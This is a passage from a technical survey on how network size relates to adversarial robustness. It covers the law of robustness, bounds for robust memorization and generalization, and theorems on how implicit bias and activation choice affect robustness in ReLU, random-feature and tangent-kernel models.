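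Isoperimetry also limits class stability directly, whatever the number of parameters. Under a single isoperimetric distribution, nearly every point lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of any region that holds half the probability, so a classifier that divides such inputs evenly has a low $S(f)$. Extra parameters can raise $S(f)$ to order 1 only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label, or if the classes form separate clusters. Useful classifiers belong to the second case, so the version that matters in practice is the extension to mixtures, which von Berg and colleagues mention but do not develop.

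They also tested the effect of width by training fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. They trained each network only on ordinary images, until it classified at least 99% of them correctly. To estimate each test image's distance to the boundary, they ran several attacks with increasing limits and recorded the smallest change that altered the prediction.

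On CIFAR-10, average distance and test accuracy both rose with width and then leveled off. On MNIST, average distance also rose with width in networks with step-shaped activations. Since none of these networks trained on attacked images, the results suggest that width alone can move the boundary away from typical inputs. However, the experiments do not test the $nd$ threshold, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

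Eight-layer networks on MNIST were an exception, because their average distance at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues suspected the length of training, since the narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% and the widest only two. Training keeps pushing the boundary away from images the network already classifies correctly, so the extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage. When every width got seven passes, distance rose with width throughout. The rise also returned at widths up to 16,384, where training times were similar.

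The estimated distances can be too high, because an attack may miss a closer point across the boundary. They can also be too low, because images that no attack could flip within a distance of 2.0 counted as exactly 2.0. This happened mostly with the largest networks, so the cap probably hides part of their advantage.

Von Berg and colleagues also tested the role of isoperimetry with artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, labeled by a simple linear rule. When the data were tightly concentrated, average distance rose with width and then leveled off, as it did on the image datasets. When they increased the variance, and with it the isoperimetry constant $c$, the widest networks had smaller distances than some narrower ones. They caution that confirming this would take a broader range of widths and more complex data.

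## Parameter counts for robust fitting and for robustness on new inputs

The law of robustness measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the worst-case slope over the whole input space. A defender may only need the model's answer to stay correct within some distance of each example. Theorems about this weaker requirement give very different parameter counts from the law's $nd$.

### Robust memorization

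A network robustly memorizes a training set if it outputs each training point's label at every input within some radius $\mu$ of that point. The labels can be arbitrary, and the network can output anything outside these balls.

The difficulty depends on how close together the differently labeled points are. Let $s$ be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, define the robustness ratio, written here as $\lambda$, by

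$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{s}.$$

If the closest cat and dog photographs are 10 apart, then $s = 5$, and a protected radius of 2.5 gives $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 1$ the balls around the closest pair touch, and no continuous function can have two different values at the point where they meet. Only the ratio $\lambda$ matters, because enlarging all the data and shrinking the first layer's weights by the same factor leaves the problem unchanged.

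The baseline is ordinary memorization, where $\lambda = 0$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that about $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough to memorize $n$ points, and older results imply that fewer are not enough. For 10,000 points, that is about 100 parameters. Arbitrary binary labels for these points contain 10,000 bits of information, so each parameter needs about 100 bits. With ordinary 32-bit weights, 100 parameters could hold only 3,200 bits.

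### From tiny radii to large ones

Kim and colleagues bounded the number of parameters from both sides over the whole range of $\lambda$. Their lower bound has the order of

$$\big(\lambda^2\min(n,d)+1\big)\,d+\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}},\,\sqrt d\right)\sqrt n .$$

Their upper bound has a different form in each of three ranges. The last two columns of the table below give the total parameter counts for $n = 10{,}000$ points in $d = 100$ dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The totals that suffice include $d$ extra parameters for reading the input.

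| Range of $\lambda$ | Sufficient, besides $d$ | Example | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt n$ | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | 200 | 200 |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^{1/4}\lambda^{1/2}$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | 3,300 | 200 |
| from there to 1 | $n\,d^2\lambda^4$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 6.3 million | 2,700 |

In the first range the two bounds agree, so robustness requires no extra parameters. But this range covers only extremely small radii, up to two millionths of $s$ in the example and up to about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ of $s$ with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10.

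In the middle range, the guarantee allows the network to be wrong on a small fraction of each protected ball. That fraction can be made as small as one likes, but not zero. This is fine against random noise, but an attacker can search for the inputs the network gets wrong. Kim and colleagues remove the error by adding neurons whose output jumps between two values, which ordinary ReLU networks cannot do.

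For larger ratios, the cost appears first in the width of the network. Kim and colleagues found a dataset for which the first layer must have at least

$$\lambda^2 \min(n-1,\,d)$$

neurons. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$ this is $0.25 \times 100 = 25$ neurons. Each has 100 weights and a constant, so the first layer alone needs 2,525 parameters, with no hidden constants in this case.

A simple dataset proves this. It has one point at the origin with label 2 and a point with label 1 at distance 1 along each of the $d$ coordinate axes, so $s = 1/2$ and the protected radius is $\lambda/2$. The first layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, so it gives the same output for two inputs whose difference $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. Such vectors form a subspace of dimension at least $d - m$. An input near the origin and an input near an axis point can differ by any vector within $\lambda$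 of that axis point, so the subspace must be at least $\lambda$ from all $d$ axis points. But every subspace of dimension $d - m$ comes within $\sqrt{m/d}$ of at least one of them, so $\lambda \le \sqrt{m/d}$, or $m \ge \lambda^2 d$. With 24 neurons and $d = 100$, some axis point lies within 0.49 of the subspace, which is too close for $\lambda = 0.5$.

A linear rule that adds up the coordinates also separates these classes, but its boundary passes within $1/(2\sqrt d)$ of the origin. One neuron is therefore enough up to $\lambda = 1/\sqrt d$, which matches the formula. But if distance means the largest change to any one coordinate, as in the usual attacks on images, the first layer needs the full $\min(n-1, d)$ neurons for every ratio above one half.

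The upper bounds reverse the same geometric argument by projecting the data from $d$ dimensions to $m$. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between differently labeled points by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ but does not enlarge the protected balls, so the balls stay apart as long as $\lambda \le 0.4\sqrt{m/d}$. When $\lambda$ is small, $m$ can be as low as about $\log n$. The network then divides the projected space into numbered cells and uses the $\sqrt n$ method to memorize a label for each occupied cell. When $\lambda$ is larger, $m$ has to grow in proportion to $\lambda^2 d$. The construction then uses about $n$ layers of width $m$, each with about $m^2$ weights, for a total of about $n d^2 \lambda^4$ parameters.

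The constants affect this estimate. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the condition would require $m = 156$, but the data have only 100 dimensions, so the projection doesn't reduce the dimension. A total nearer to $nd^2 = 100$ million is then more realistic than the 6.3 million in the table. The true requirement lies somewhere between a few thousand and many millions of parameters, and nobody has determined where.

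Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied how the protected radius depends on width when the network is narrower than the data dimension. With $k$ neurons per layer, their upper and lower bounds on the radius both shrink roughly as $n^{-2/k}$. Keeping the radius from shrinking as data accumulate therefore requires a width proportional to $\log n$, and the $\sqrt n$ memorizers, whose width is fixed at 12, must eventually lose robustness. However, the constant in the impossibility result is 2,416, so for a width of 12 the result starts to exclude otherwise feasible radii only at around $10^{22}$ points. Egosi and colleagues also proved that a width of $d + 6$ is enough for every ratio below 1, if the network is deep enough.

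### Why $\sqrt{nd}$ and $nd$ can both be right

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that robust memorization takes at least about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. In the running example, that is 1,000 parameters, while the law of robustness requires $nd$, or 1 million. Kim and colleagues showed that the $\sqrt{nd}$ bound holds once $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt{1-1/d}$, which is 0.995 for $d = 100$.

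Most of the difference comes from the precision of the weights. The argument for $\sqrt{nd}$ uses the VC dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If two protected balls with different labels almost touch, one can choose their centers so that each of $d$ test points lies on the surface of the ball with the desired label. Each pair of training points then determines $d$ test labels, so a class that can robustly memorize every set of $n$ points has a VC dimension of at least about $nd/2$. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters is at most of order $p^2$, so $p$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd}$.

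To get anywhere near $p^2$, a network needs weights with a great many digits. If each weight has $B$ bits, Kim and colleagues cite a tighter limit of order

$$p\,(B+\log p).$$

Storing a million labels in 1,000 weights takes about 1,000 bits per weight. If $B$ is fixed at 32, the same argument requires $p$ to grow like $nd$, up to a logarithmic factor. The law of robustness gives $nd$ directly because it assumes moderately sized weights and counts functions only to limited precision. Bubeck and Sellke describe an earlier VC-dimension result of order $nd$ by Gao and colleagues as a restricted version of their own law.

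The same accounting explains how $\sqrt n$ parameters can be enough at tiny radii. In the first two ranges of the table, the number of parameters times the bits per parameter is about $n$, so the class of networks has about $2^n$ members. By the law's counting argument, any member that fits random labels must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt d$. These networks are robust only at radii up to about $s/(5\sqrt d)$, which a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$ allows.

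The two notions of robustness also differ. If a function fits labels of $\pm1$ exactly and has Lipschitz constant $L$, its sign stays correct within a distance of $1/L$ from every training point. But a robust memorizer can be very steep between the balls around training points, and it has to be when the robustness ratio $\lambda$ is near 1. With $s = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the output must go from $-1$ to $+1$ across a gap of 0.014, which requires a slope of over 140.

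Finally, the theorems apply to different datasets. A bound for robust memorization applies to networks that must be able to handle every dataset, so one hard dataset is enough to prove it. The law applies to almost every random sample from a noisy distribution. It doesn't cover the dataset with one point on each axis, whose labels contain no noise.

For ratios below one half, Li and colleagues also proved that about $nd$ parameters suffice, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) describes how such a network can work. For each training point, a small subnetwork with about $d$ parameters computes the distance from the input to that point, and two more ReLU neurons switch on the stored label when the distance is below the protected radius. This is roughly Bubeck and Sellke's lookup table built from ReLU neurons.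 Kim and colleagues' upper bound can exceed $nd$ partly because they count every entry of the weight matrices, whereas Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights.

### New inputs can require exponentially many parameters

A lookup table protects only the examples stored in it. To be robust on new inputs, a classifier has to be correct around every input that the two classes can produce. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of possible inputs in the two classes, at least $2s$ apart. A robust classifier then always exists. Li and colleagues give the formula

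$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)},$$

which is positive near $A$, negative near $B$, and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/s$. It makes no errors under any attack of radius less than $s$.

Yang and colleagues used this fact in 2020 to argue that robustness is not inherently hard. They observed that the classes in real image datasets lie much farther apart than the usual attacks can move an image, and they blamed the poor results on training methods. Li and colleagues replied that a function can exist, and even be smooth, when no network of reasonable size can represent it. The general construction for approximating $f^*$ uses a number of parameters exponential in $d$.

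If all we know about the classes is that they are well separated, even ordinary accuracy can require exponential size. That says little about robustness, so Li and colleagues turned to classes that a flat plane separates perfectly. A linear classifier with $d + 1$ parameters is then always right on unaltered inputs. They proved that there are still classes of this type for which every ReLU network with fewer than about

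$$(2s)^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters has a robust error above some fixed constant on new inputs. This holds however small the attack radius is as a fraction of $s$. With $d = 100$ and classes 0.1 apart in a unit cube, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{16}$ parameters.

In the proof's example, the first 99 coordinates place each input on a grid of $10^{99}$ positions, with 10 per side. The last coordinate encodes the class as 0.5 plus a tiny amount for one class and 0.5 minus the same amount for the other. Each grid position contains a single input, and its class can be chosen arbitrarily.

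Without an attacker, the last coordinate gives the answer. But an attacker who can move the input by slightly more than the tiny amount can set that coordinate to exactly 0.5, erasing its information. The classifier must then determine the class from the grid position. Suppose networks with $M$ parameters could do this for every possible assignment of classes. A single larger architecture with about $M^3$ parameters could then represent all of them, so its VC dimension would be at least the number of grid positions. VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so $M$ must be exponential in $d$. Allowing errors at 10% of the positions barely reduces the required size, since a counting argument still gives a VC dimension of at least 5% of the number of positions. The same reasoning applies to other model families whose VC dimension is polynomial in their size, including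 networks with sigmoid neurons.

This is a result at the existence level, so no training method can get around it.

### What "worst case" leaves open

The theorem proves that hard pairs of classes exist, but not that cats and dogs are such a pair, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

The classes in the construction are linearly separable, but every input lies almost on the separating plane. The example is hard because the attacker can erase the only simple clue to the class. If the plane were farther from both classes than the attacker could reach, the linear classifier would itself be robust, with $d + 1$ parameters.

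The assignment of classes to grid positions also has no pattern. A training set could cover only a negligible part of the $10^{99}$ positions, and once the attacker had erased the last coordinate, a classifier would have to guess the class at the rest. Robust classification would require exponential amounts of both data and parameters, so a larger network alone would not help. In natural images, neighboring inputs usually provide some information about each other.

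Natural data may also occupy a much smaller space than their pixel count suggests. Li and colleagues considered inputs on a $k$-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, inside the $d$-dimensional space. The sufficient size is then exponential in $k$ instead of $d$, up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent. But for this upper bound they assume that the attacker also stays on the manifold. Ordinary pixel attacks do not, since adding a faint pattern to a photograph usually produces an image that no camera would have recorded.

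They also proved a lower bound that is exponential in $k$, for manifolds that meet a curvature condition. Measuring distance by the largest change to any coordinate, it has the order of

$$\left(2s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}.$$

Li and colleagues cite work that reduces the MNIST digits to about 10 dimensions. With $k = 10$, the expression exceeds 1 only if the classes are less than about 0.11 apart, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The standard attack on MNIST changes pixels by up to 0.3, so a classifier can resist it on every input only if the classes are more than 0.6 apart. At that separation the expression is far below 1, so unless the hidden constant is very large, the bound does not rule out a small robust network for MNIST.

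Li and colleagues conjecture that the widely observed drop in robust accuracy on new inputs comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks rather than from bad algorithms. Their theorems show that this could be true, but not how complicated a robust boundary between natural classes would have to be.

For networks between the two extremes, Li and Li start with one of moderate size that is accurate on ordinary new inputs but fragile. Adding about $nd$ parameters can make it output the stored label within the protected radius of each training point and leave its output unchanged elsewhere. The resulting network is robust on the training set and still accurate on ordinary new inputs, but it remains fragile when new inputs are attacked. Adversarially trained networks often look like this. Whether training produces such a solution depends on which of the many possible fits gradient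 descent reaches.

They also trained image classifiers of several sizes against attacks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64% for the narrowest network to 99.6% for one with ten times as many channels per layer. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed as the networks grew further. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained against attacks failed even on the training set and gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked for them. This order fits the theory, in which robust fitting requires far fewer parameters than robust generalization. But the gap began to narrow at sizes nowhere near exponential in the number of pixels, which suggests that natural images are easier than the worst case.

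### Linking the law of robustness to new inputs

The law of robustness concerns smooth functions that fit noisy training data, and the exponential bound concerns robust error on new inputs. More and colleagues tried to connect the two, starting from their lemma that smooth functions that fit noise have higher robust error on new inputs than on their training examples. With the figures used earlier, the lemma guarantees a gap of 0.05 at $L = 1$, but the guarantee disappears at about $L = 2.3$ because a steep function may be fragile on the training examples too.

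They then asked how smooth a function with such a gap can be. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs. Functions in a class with low complexity cannot have a large gap between training and new data. Very smooth functions form such a class, so a function with a large gap cannot be too smooth.

For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, this gives the order $n^{1/d}$, which Wu and colleagues had also found without an attacker. The attacker does not change the order because taking the worst input within the attacker's reach at most doubles the bound on the complexity of the squared errors.

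The result changes when they consider only functions whose squared robust loss on new data, squared once more and averaged, is at most $r$. Leaving out constants in the fraction and a term for statistical confidence, the bound becomes

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2-\epsilon}+D\,n^{-1/d}+\rho\sqrt{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\epsilon-2C\,n^{-1/d}-2C\sqrt{r/n}.$$

As before, $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, $\epsilon$ is how far the training error is below it, and $\rho$ is how far the attacker can move an input. $D$ is the diameter of the input region, and $C$ depends only on $d$. The bound now depends on $\rho$, but a larger $\rho$ weakens it because the guaranteed gap shrinks, so the formula does not imply that resisting stronger attacks takes a steeper function or a larger network.

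It is also informative only when $\Delta$ is positive, which requires a very large amount of data in high dimension. Even if $C$ were 1 and $d$ only 10, making $\Delta$ positive at $\epsilon = 0.08$ would require about $10^{14}$ examples. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, so $\Delta$ would be positive only if $C$ were very small.

More and colleagues did not prove that a low robust training error and a small Lipschitz constant together guarantee robustness on new inputs, which is the result practitioners would want. They ran no experiments and proved their results for squared error, while classifiers usually train on other losses. The number of parameters does not appear in their bounds, and they note that it would enter only under further assumptions, such as isoperimetry. Their result therefore cannot show whether a larger network would narrow the gap.

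## Theorems on what training finds in large models

Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training examples equally well, but some of these fits may be robust and others fragile. Researchers call a training method's tendency towards some fits over others its implicit bias. For simple models, theorems about this bias can show whether ordinary training reaches a robust fit once the model is large enough for one to exist.

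### Random features and tangent kernels

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies models of the form $f(x) = \Phi(x)\cdot\theta$, where $\Phi(x)$ is a list of $p$ features computed from the input. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Because the output is linear in $\theta$, gradient descent on squared error converges to the weights closest to its starting point among all those that fit the data perfectly.

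The random-feature model is a two-layer network in which only the output layer is trained. Each feature is $\phi(v_j \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function and $v_j$ is a fixed vector of random weights, so $k$ neurons give $k$ parameters. The neural tangent kernel model approximates a network whose hidden weights are trained but move only slightly. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each hidden weight, evaluated at the random starting values. A hidden layer of $2k$ neurons gives $p = 2kd$ parameters.

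Bombari and colleagues measure robustness at a new input $z$ by the sensitivity

$$S(z) = \|z\|\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|.$$

An attack that moves $z$ by a fraction $\delta$ of its length can change the output by about $\delta\,S(z)$. For the 8/255 attack on images, $\delta$ is about 0.06. A model counts as robust if $S(z)$ stays bounded as the number of data points and their dimension grow. The Lipschitz constant is the model's steepest slope over all inputs, while $S(z)$ describes its sensitivity at a typical new input.

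They proved that the sensitivity of a random features model is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons it has. The theorem assumes isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels, many more neurons than examples or input dimensions, and $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$. It also requires an activation whose slope has a nonzero average over standard normal inputs. The general law does not imply this result, because its bound, $\sqrt{nd/p}$, goes to zero as $p$ grows.

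The number of neurons, $k$, cancels during the proof. Fitting the noise makes the sensitivity at least proportional to a quantity built from two matrices. The "interaction matrix" measures how the slopes of the features at $z$ line up with the features of the training examples, and its size is about $k\sqrt{n/d}$. The kernel contains the similarities between training examples, and its largest eigenvalue is of order $kn/d$ when $n$ exceeds $d$. Dividing the first size by the second leaves $\sqrt{d/n}$. Multiplying by the input's length, which is $\sqrt d$ in this scaling, gives $d/\sqrt n$, which is at least $n^{1/6}$ when $n$ is below $d^{3/2}$. For the dimensions of CIFAR-10, $d/\sqrt n$ is about 14 and $n^{1/6}$ is about 6, ignoring unknown constants. The guaranteed growth is slow, since a tenfold increase in $n^{1/6}$ requires a million times as much data.

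The tangent kernel model behaves differently if the activation is even, meaning $\phi(-u) = \phi(u)$. Once $k$ is at least of order $n$, its sensitivity is at most of order

$$\log k\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

This matches the general law's lower bound up to the logarithm, so the model becomes robust once $p is far enough above $nd$. The size the law requires is therefore also sufficient for this model, without any training on attacked inputs. Gradient descent on the actual two-layer network finds a similar solution if the starting weights are suitably rescaled. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that some two-layer network attains this rate, and the theorem confirms it for a slightly different measure of robustness.

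The proof also assumes that $k$ is at most of order $d$. Together with the condition on $n$, this limits the robust case to datasets with no more examples than input dimensions, up to a constant. CIFAR-10 has sixteen times as many examples as input dimensions. Bombari and colleagues call the assumption purely technical, but nobody has yet removed it.

### The average slope of the activation

These two theorems differ in both the activation and the model, so either could explain the contrast. Bombari and colleagues' experiments suggest that the activation explains it. They tested both models with $\tanh$, whose slope is positive everywhere, and $x^2$, whose slope averages to zero. The data were artificial Gaussian inputs and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

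| Model | $x^2$ | $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | sensitivity keeps falling as neurons are added | sensitivity levels off at a much higher value |
| Tangent kernel | sensitivity keeps falling as neurons are added | sensitivity levels off about ten times higher |

A limiting case explains this pattern. With very many neurons, both models approach a function of the form

$$f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{x_i\cdot z}{d}\right),$$

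where $\kappa$ depends only on the model and its activation. The gradient at $z$ adds up the training inputs, each weighted by $\alpha_i\,\kappa'(x_i \cdot z/d)$. In high dimension a new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so $x_i \cdot z/d$ is close to 0 and the gradient depends mainly on $\kappa'(0)$. In both models $\kappa'(0)$ is proportional to the square of the activation's average slope. With $x^2$ it is zero, and the noisy training labels barely tilt the function at new inputs. With $\tanh$ it is positive, and adding neurons only brings the model closer to a limit that is itself fragile. The ReLU function has an average slope of one half, which puts it with $\tanh$, although the theorem formally requires a smoothed version.

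### Fitting the noise or stopping early

All these models train until they fit every label. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, instead followed an idealized, infinitely wide tangent-kernel network through training, with the input dimension fixed while the data grow. They measured the expected worst squared difference, within an attack radius $r$, between the network's prediction and the true function's value at the original input. For a true function of smoothness $s$, no method can improve on the order

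$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The first term is the error due to the attack, which remains even with unlimited data. The second is the usual error from learning from a finite sample.

A network achieves this rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits the noisy labels exactly, its error under attack diverges. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' bound of order $n^{1/d}$, under which a function that fits noise in a fixed dimension gets steeper without limit as $n$ grows. The network is infinitely wide in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from when training stops. Hou and colleagues also examined a "spiky" estimator that fits the noise and still predicts well on average. Its error under attack is infinite after a finite training time, so measuring ordinary test error would not reveal the problem.

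### Small weights and nearby boundaries

Kernel models leave out much of what real networks do, because their features never change. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers learn, trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on two standard classification losses.

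Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already found where this process leads. Once the network classifies all training examples correctly, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles down. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of

$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training example.}$$

Training therefore favors networks that use small weights to separate the examples. In a linear classifier, this is the same as putting the boundary as far as possible from the examples, but in a ReLU network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples.

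Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training points, one on each coordinate axis at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Half have label $+1$ and half $-1$. Consider two networks, each with one neuron per point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j} y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2\,x_j\cdot x}{d}-1\right),\qquad g(x)=\sum_{j} y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_j\cdot x}{d}\right).$$

Both output exactly $y_i$ at every $x_i$, but $g$ has smaller weights. In $f$, the constant $-1$ keeps every other neuron switched off until the input has moved by $\sqrt d/2$, so no smaller change can flip the label. In $g$, every other neuron is at its threshold, so a tiny change can switch it on. From a positive point, an attacker can add $4/d$ times the sum of all the negative points. Each of the $d/2$ negative neurons then outputs only $4/d$, but together they contribute $-2$, and the total falls from 1 to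 $-1$. This change has length $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.8$ whatever the dimension. With 3,072 dimensions the inputs have length 55, so $g$ fails after a change of 5% of the input's length, while $f$ withstands any change below 50%.

Their theorem shows that gradient flow ends at networks with the same weakness whenever the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and there are not too many of them. For $m$ examples with a fixed share in each class, a single change of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the label of every training example in every network that training might reach. The result holds for any width, so adding neurons does not remove the weakness. But for random inputs it covers only about $\sqrt d$ examples, and it concerns robustness on the training set only.

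In their experiments the effect held well beyond that limit. With as many as $d^{1.5}$ random examples, at least 92% of the training points lay on the margin (within 10% of the smallest output), and the same small change to the inputs flipped the network's predictions for all of them. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs. The data form $K$ clusters, and all points in a cluster share a label. A class such as "animal" might consist of clusters for cats, dogs and horses. The cluster centers $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. The training set can be much larger than $d$, as long as it contains examples from every cluster.

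Suppose the data form 25 tight clusters in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, and the cluster centers $\mu_j$ are exactly perpendicular and have length 100. A robust network needs one neuron per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and constant $-2$. At a cluster's center, that cluster's neuron outputs 2 and the others output 0. The output changes by at most 0.04 per unit of distance, so an attacker has to move the input by at least 50 to flip the label.

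Now compare the linear classifier that adds up all the centers with their labels,

$$x \mapsto \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x .$$

It also classifies every center correctly, with output $\pm1$. But its weight vector has length $\sqrt{K/d} = 0.05$, so a change of length $\sqrt{d/K} = 20$ is enough to flip the label. The attacker moves the input slightly against all 25 clusters at once, and the effects add up.

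Frei and colleagues proved that networks trained by gradient flow, like the linear classifier, classify new inputs correctly with high probability, yet a change of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ to the inputs flips nearly all of these predictions. With about $\sqrt d$ clusters, that change is of order $d^{1/4}$, while a robust network withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. The network's width again makes no difference. *Feature Averaging* (2024) names this bias in its title. A nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be robust on tight clusters, so the data do not make this fragility unavoidable.

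The theorem's conditions are strict at realistic dimensions. The 25 tight clusters above satisfy them, but if each cluster's width equals the norm of its center, even two clusters need more than a million dimensions. The theorem also describes the limit of very long training. It therefore identifies a mechanism that could make real classifiers fragile, but doesn't show how much of their fragility that mechanism causes.

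### When the bias favors robustness

On the same kind of data, a different activation reverses the result. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^q}{\|w\|^{q-1}},$$

where $q = 1$ gives back the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, raised to the power $q-1$. A neuron that points along the average of 12 perpendicular clusters has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{12}$ with each of them, so with $q = 3$ its response shrinks by a factor of 12. A neuron that points at a single cluster loses nothing. Training then has a reason to give each cluster its own neurons.

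A higher power also makes neurons flatter near zero. In the example with one point per axis, the attacker gained by making thousands of neurons output $4/d$ each. Squaring each output cuts their total contribution from 2 to $8/d$, which is about 0.003 in 3,072 dimensions.

Min and Vidal proved that when the cluster centers have length 1, the averaging classifier fails at an attack radius of about $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.2 for 25 clusters. The classifier with one direction per cluster and $q \ge 2$ withstands attacks of radius up to nearly $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$. No classifier can withstand a larger radius when neighboring clusters have different labels, because $\sqrt2/2$ is half the distance between two centers. In 2024, the claim that training finds these classifiers was still partly a conjecture. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson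 and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal have proved that gradient flow reaches the robust solution with the new activation.

Frei and colleagues' theorem no longer implies fragility if the number of clusters $K$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, because $\sqrt{d/K}$ is then of the same order as $\sqrt d$. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied an even simpler case, in which a network with two ReLU neurons separates the points $-1$ and $+1$ on a line. Gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent both move the boundary to 0, the most robust position. But with gradient descent, from almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, so training may take too long to benefit much from the favorable bias.

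Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, found that robustness similarly depends on the particular solution in matrix sensing, which can also be viewed as training a two-layer network with quadratic activations. A larger model generally made the solution more sensitive, but sensitivity differed substantially among solutions of the same size.

### Too many parameters in adversarial regression

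Even adversarial training does not guarantee that more parameters help. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived an exact formula for the robust error of adversarially trained random-feature models. Their data follow a noisy linear rule,

$$y = \beta\cdot x + \xi,\qquad \|\beta\| = 1,$$

with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\tau^2$. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. The numbers of parameters $p$, examples $n$ and dimensions $d$ all grow in fixed proportion to one another. In simulations with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$, gradient descent closely matched the formula.

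Without an attacker, the test error peaks when $p = n$ and then falls, and the best model is infinitely large. With an attacker, the curve changes:

- For three examples per dimension, no noise and $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, robust error is lowest at a finite size with more parameters than examples. Beyond that size it rises.
- For $\varepsilon \ge 1$, robust error first rises with size, peaks at some $p$ above $n$, and then falls. It never gets below the error from always predicting 0.
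- For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 or more examples per dimension, robust error rises over the whole range of sizes in one of their settings.

An attack with $\varepsilon \ge 1$ is at least as large as the signal, which makes the result in this case less surprising. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.5$, even the true rule $\beta \cdot x$ has a robust error of about 2.6, while always predicting 0 gives 1.5. The results for weaker attacks are better evidence that model size can hurt robustness.

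Hassani and Javanmard reconcile these results with the law of robustness by pointing out that a model with fewer parameters than examples can leave the noise unfitted, which puts it outside the law, and stay smooth. The results may seem to conflict with the law because the curves cover the number of parameters it requires, and robust error can still rise in that range. Inputs in this setup have length about $\sqrt d$, so an attack of fixed size $\varepsilon$ moves them by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ of their length. For attacks this small, the law requires about $n$ parameters instead of $nd$.

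Their conclusion also depends on the task. The true rule is linear, so a very large model has little left to fit except noise. They did not study tasks with a complicated robust boundary, where additional parameters could help more. The first layer is also random and never trained, which rules out the kind of improvement that Min and Vidal found.

### Linear transformers and Gaussian mixtures

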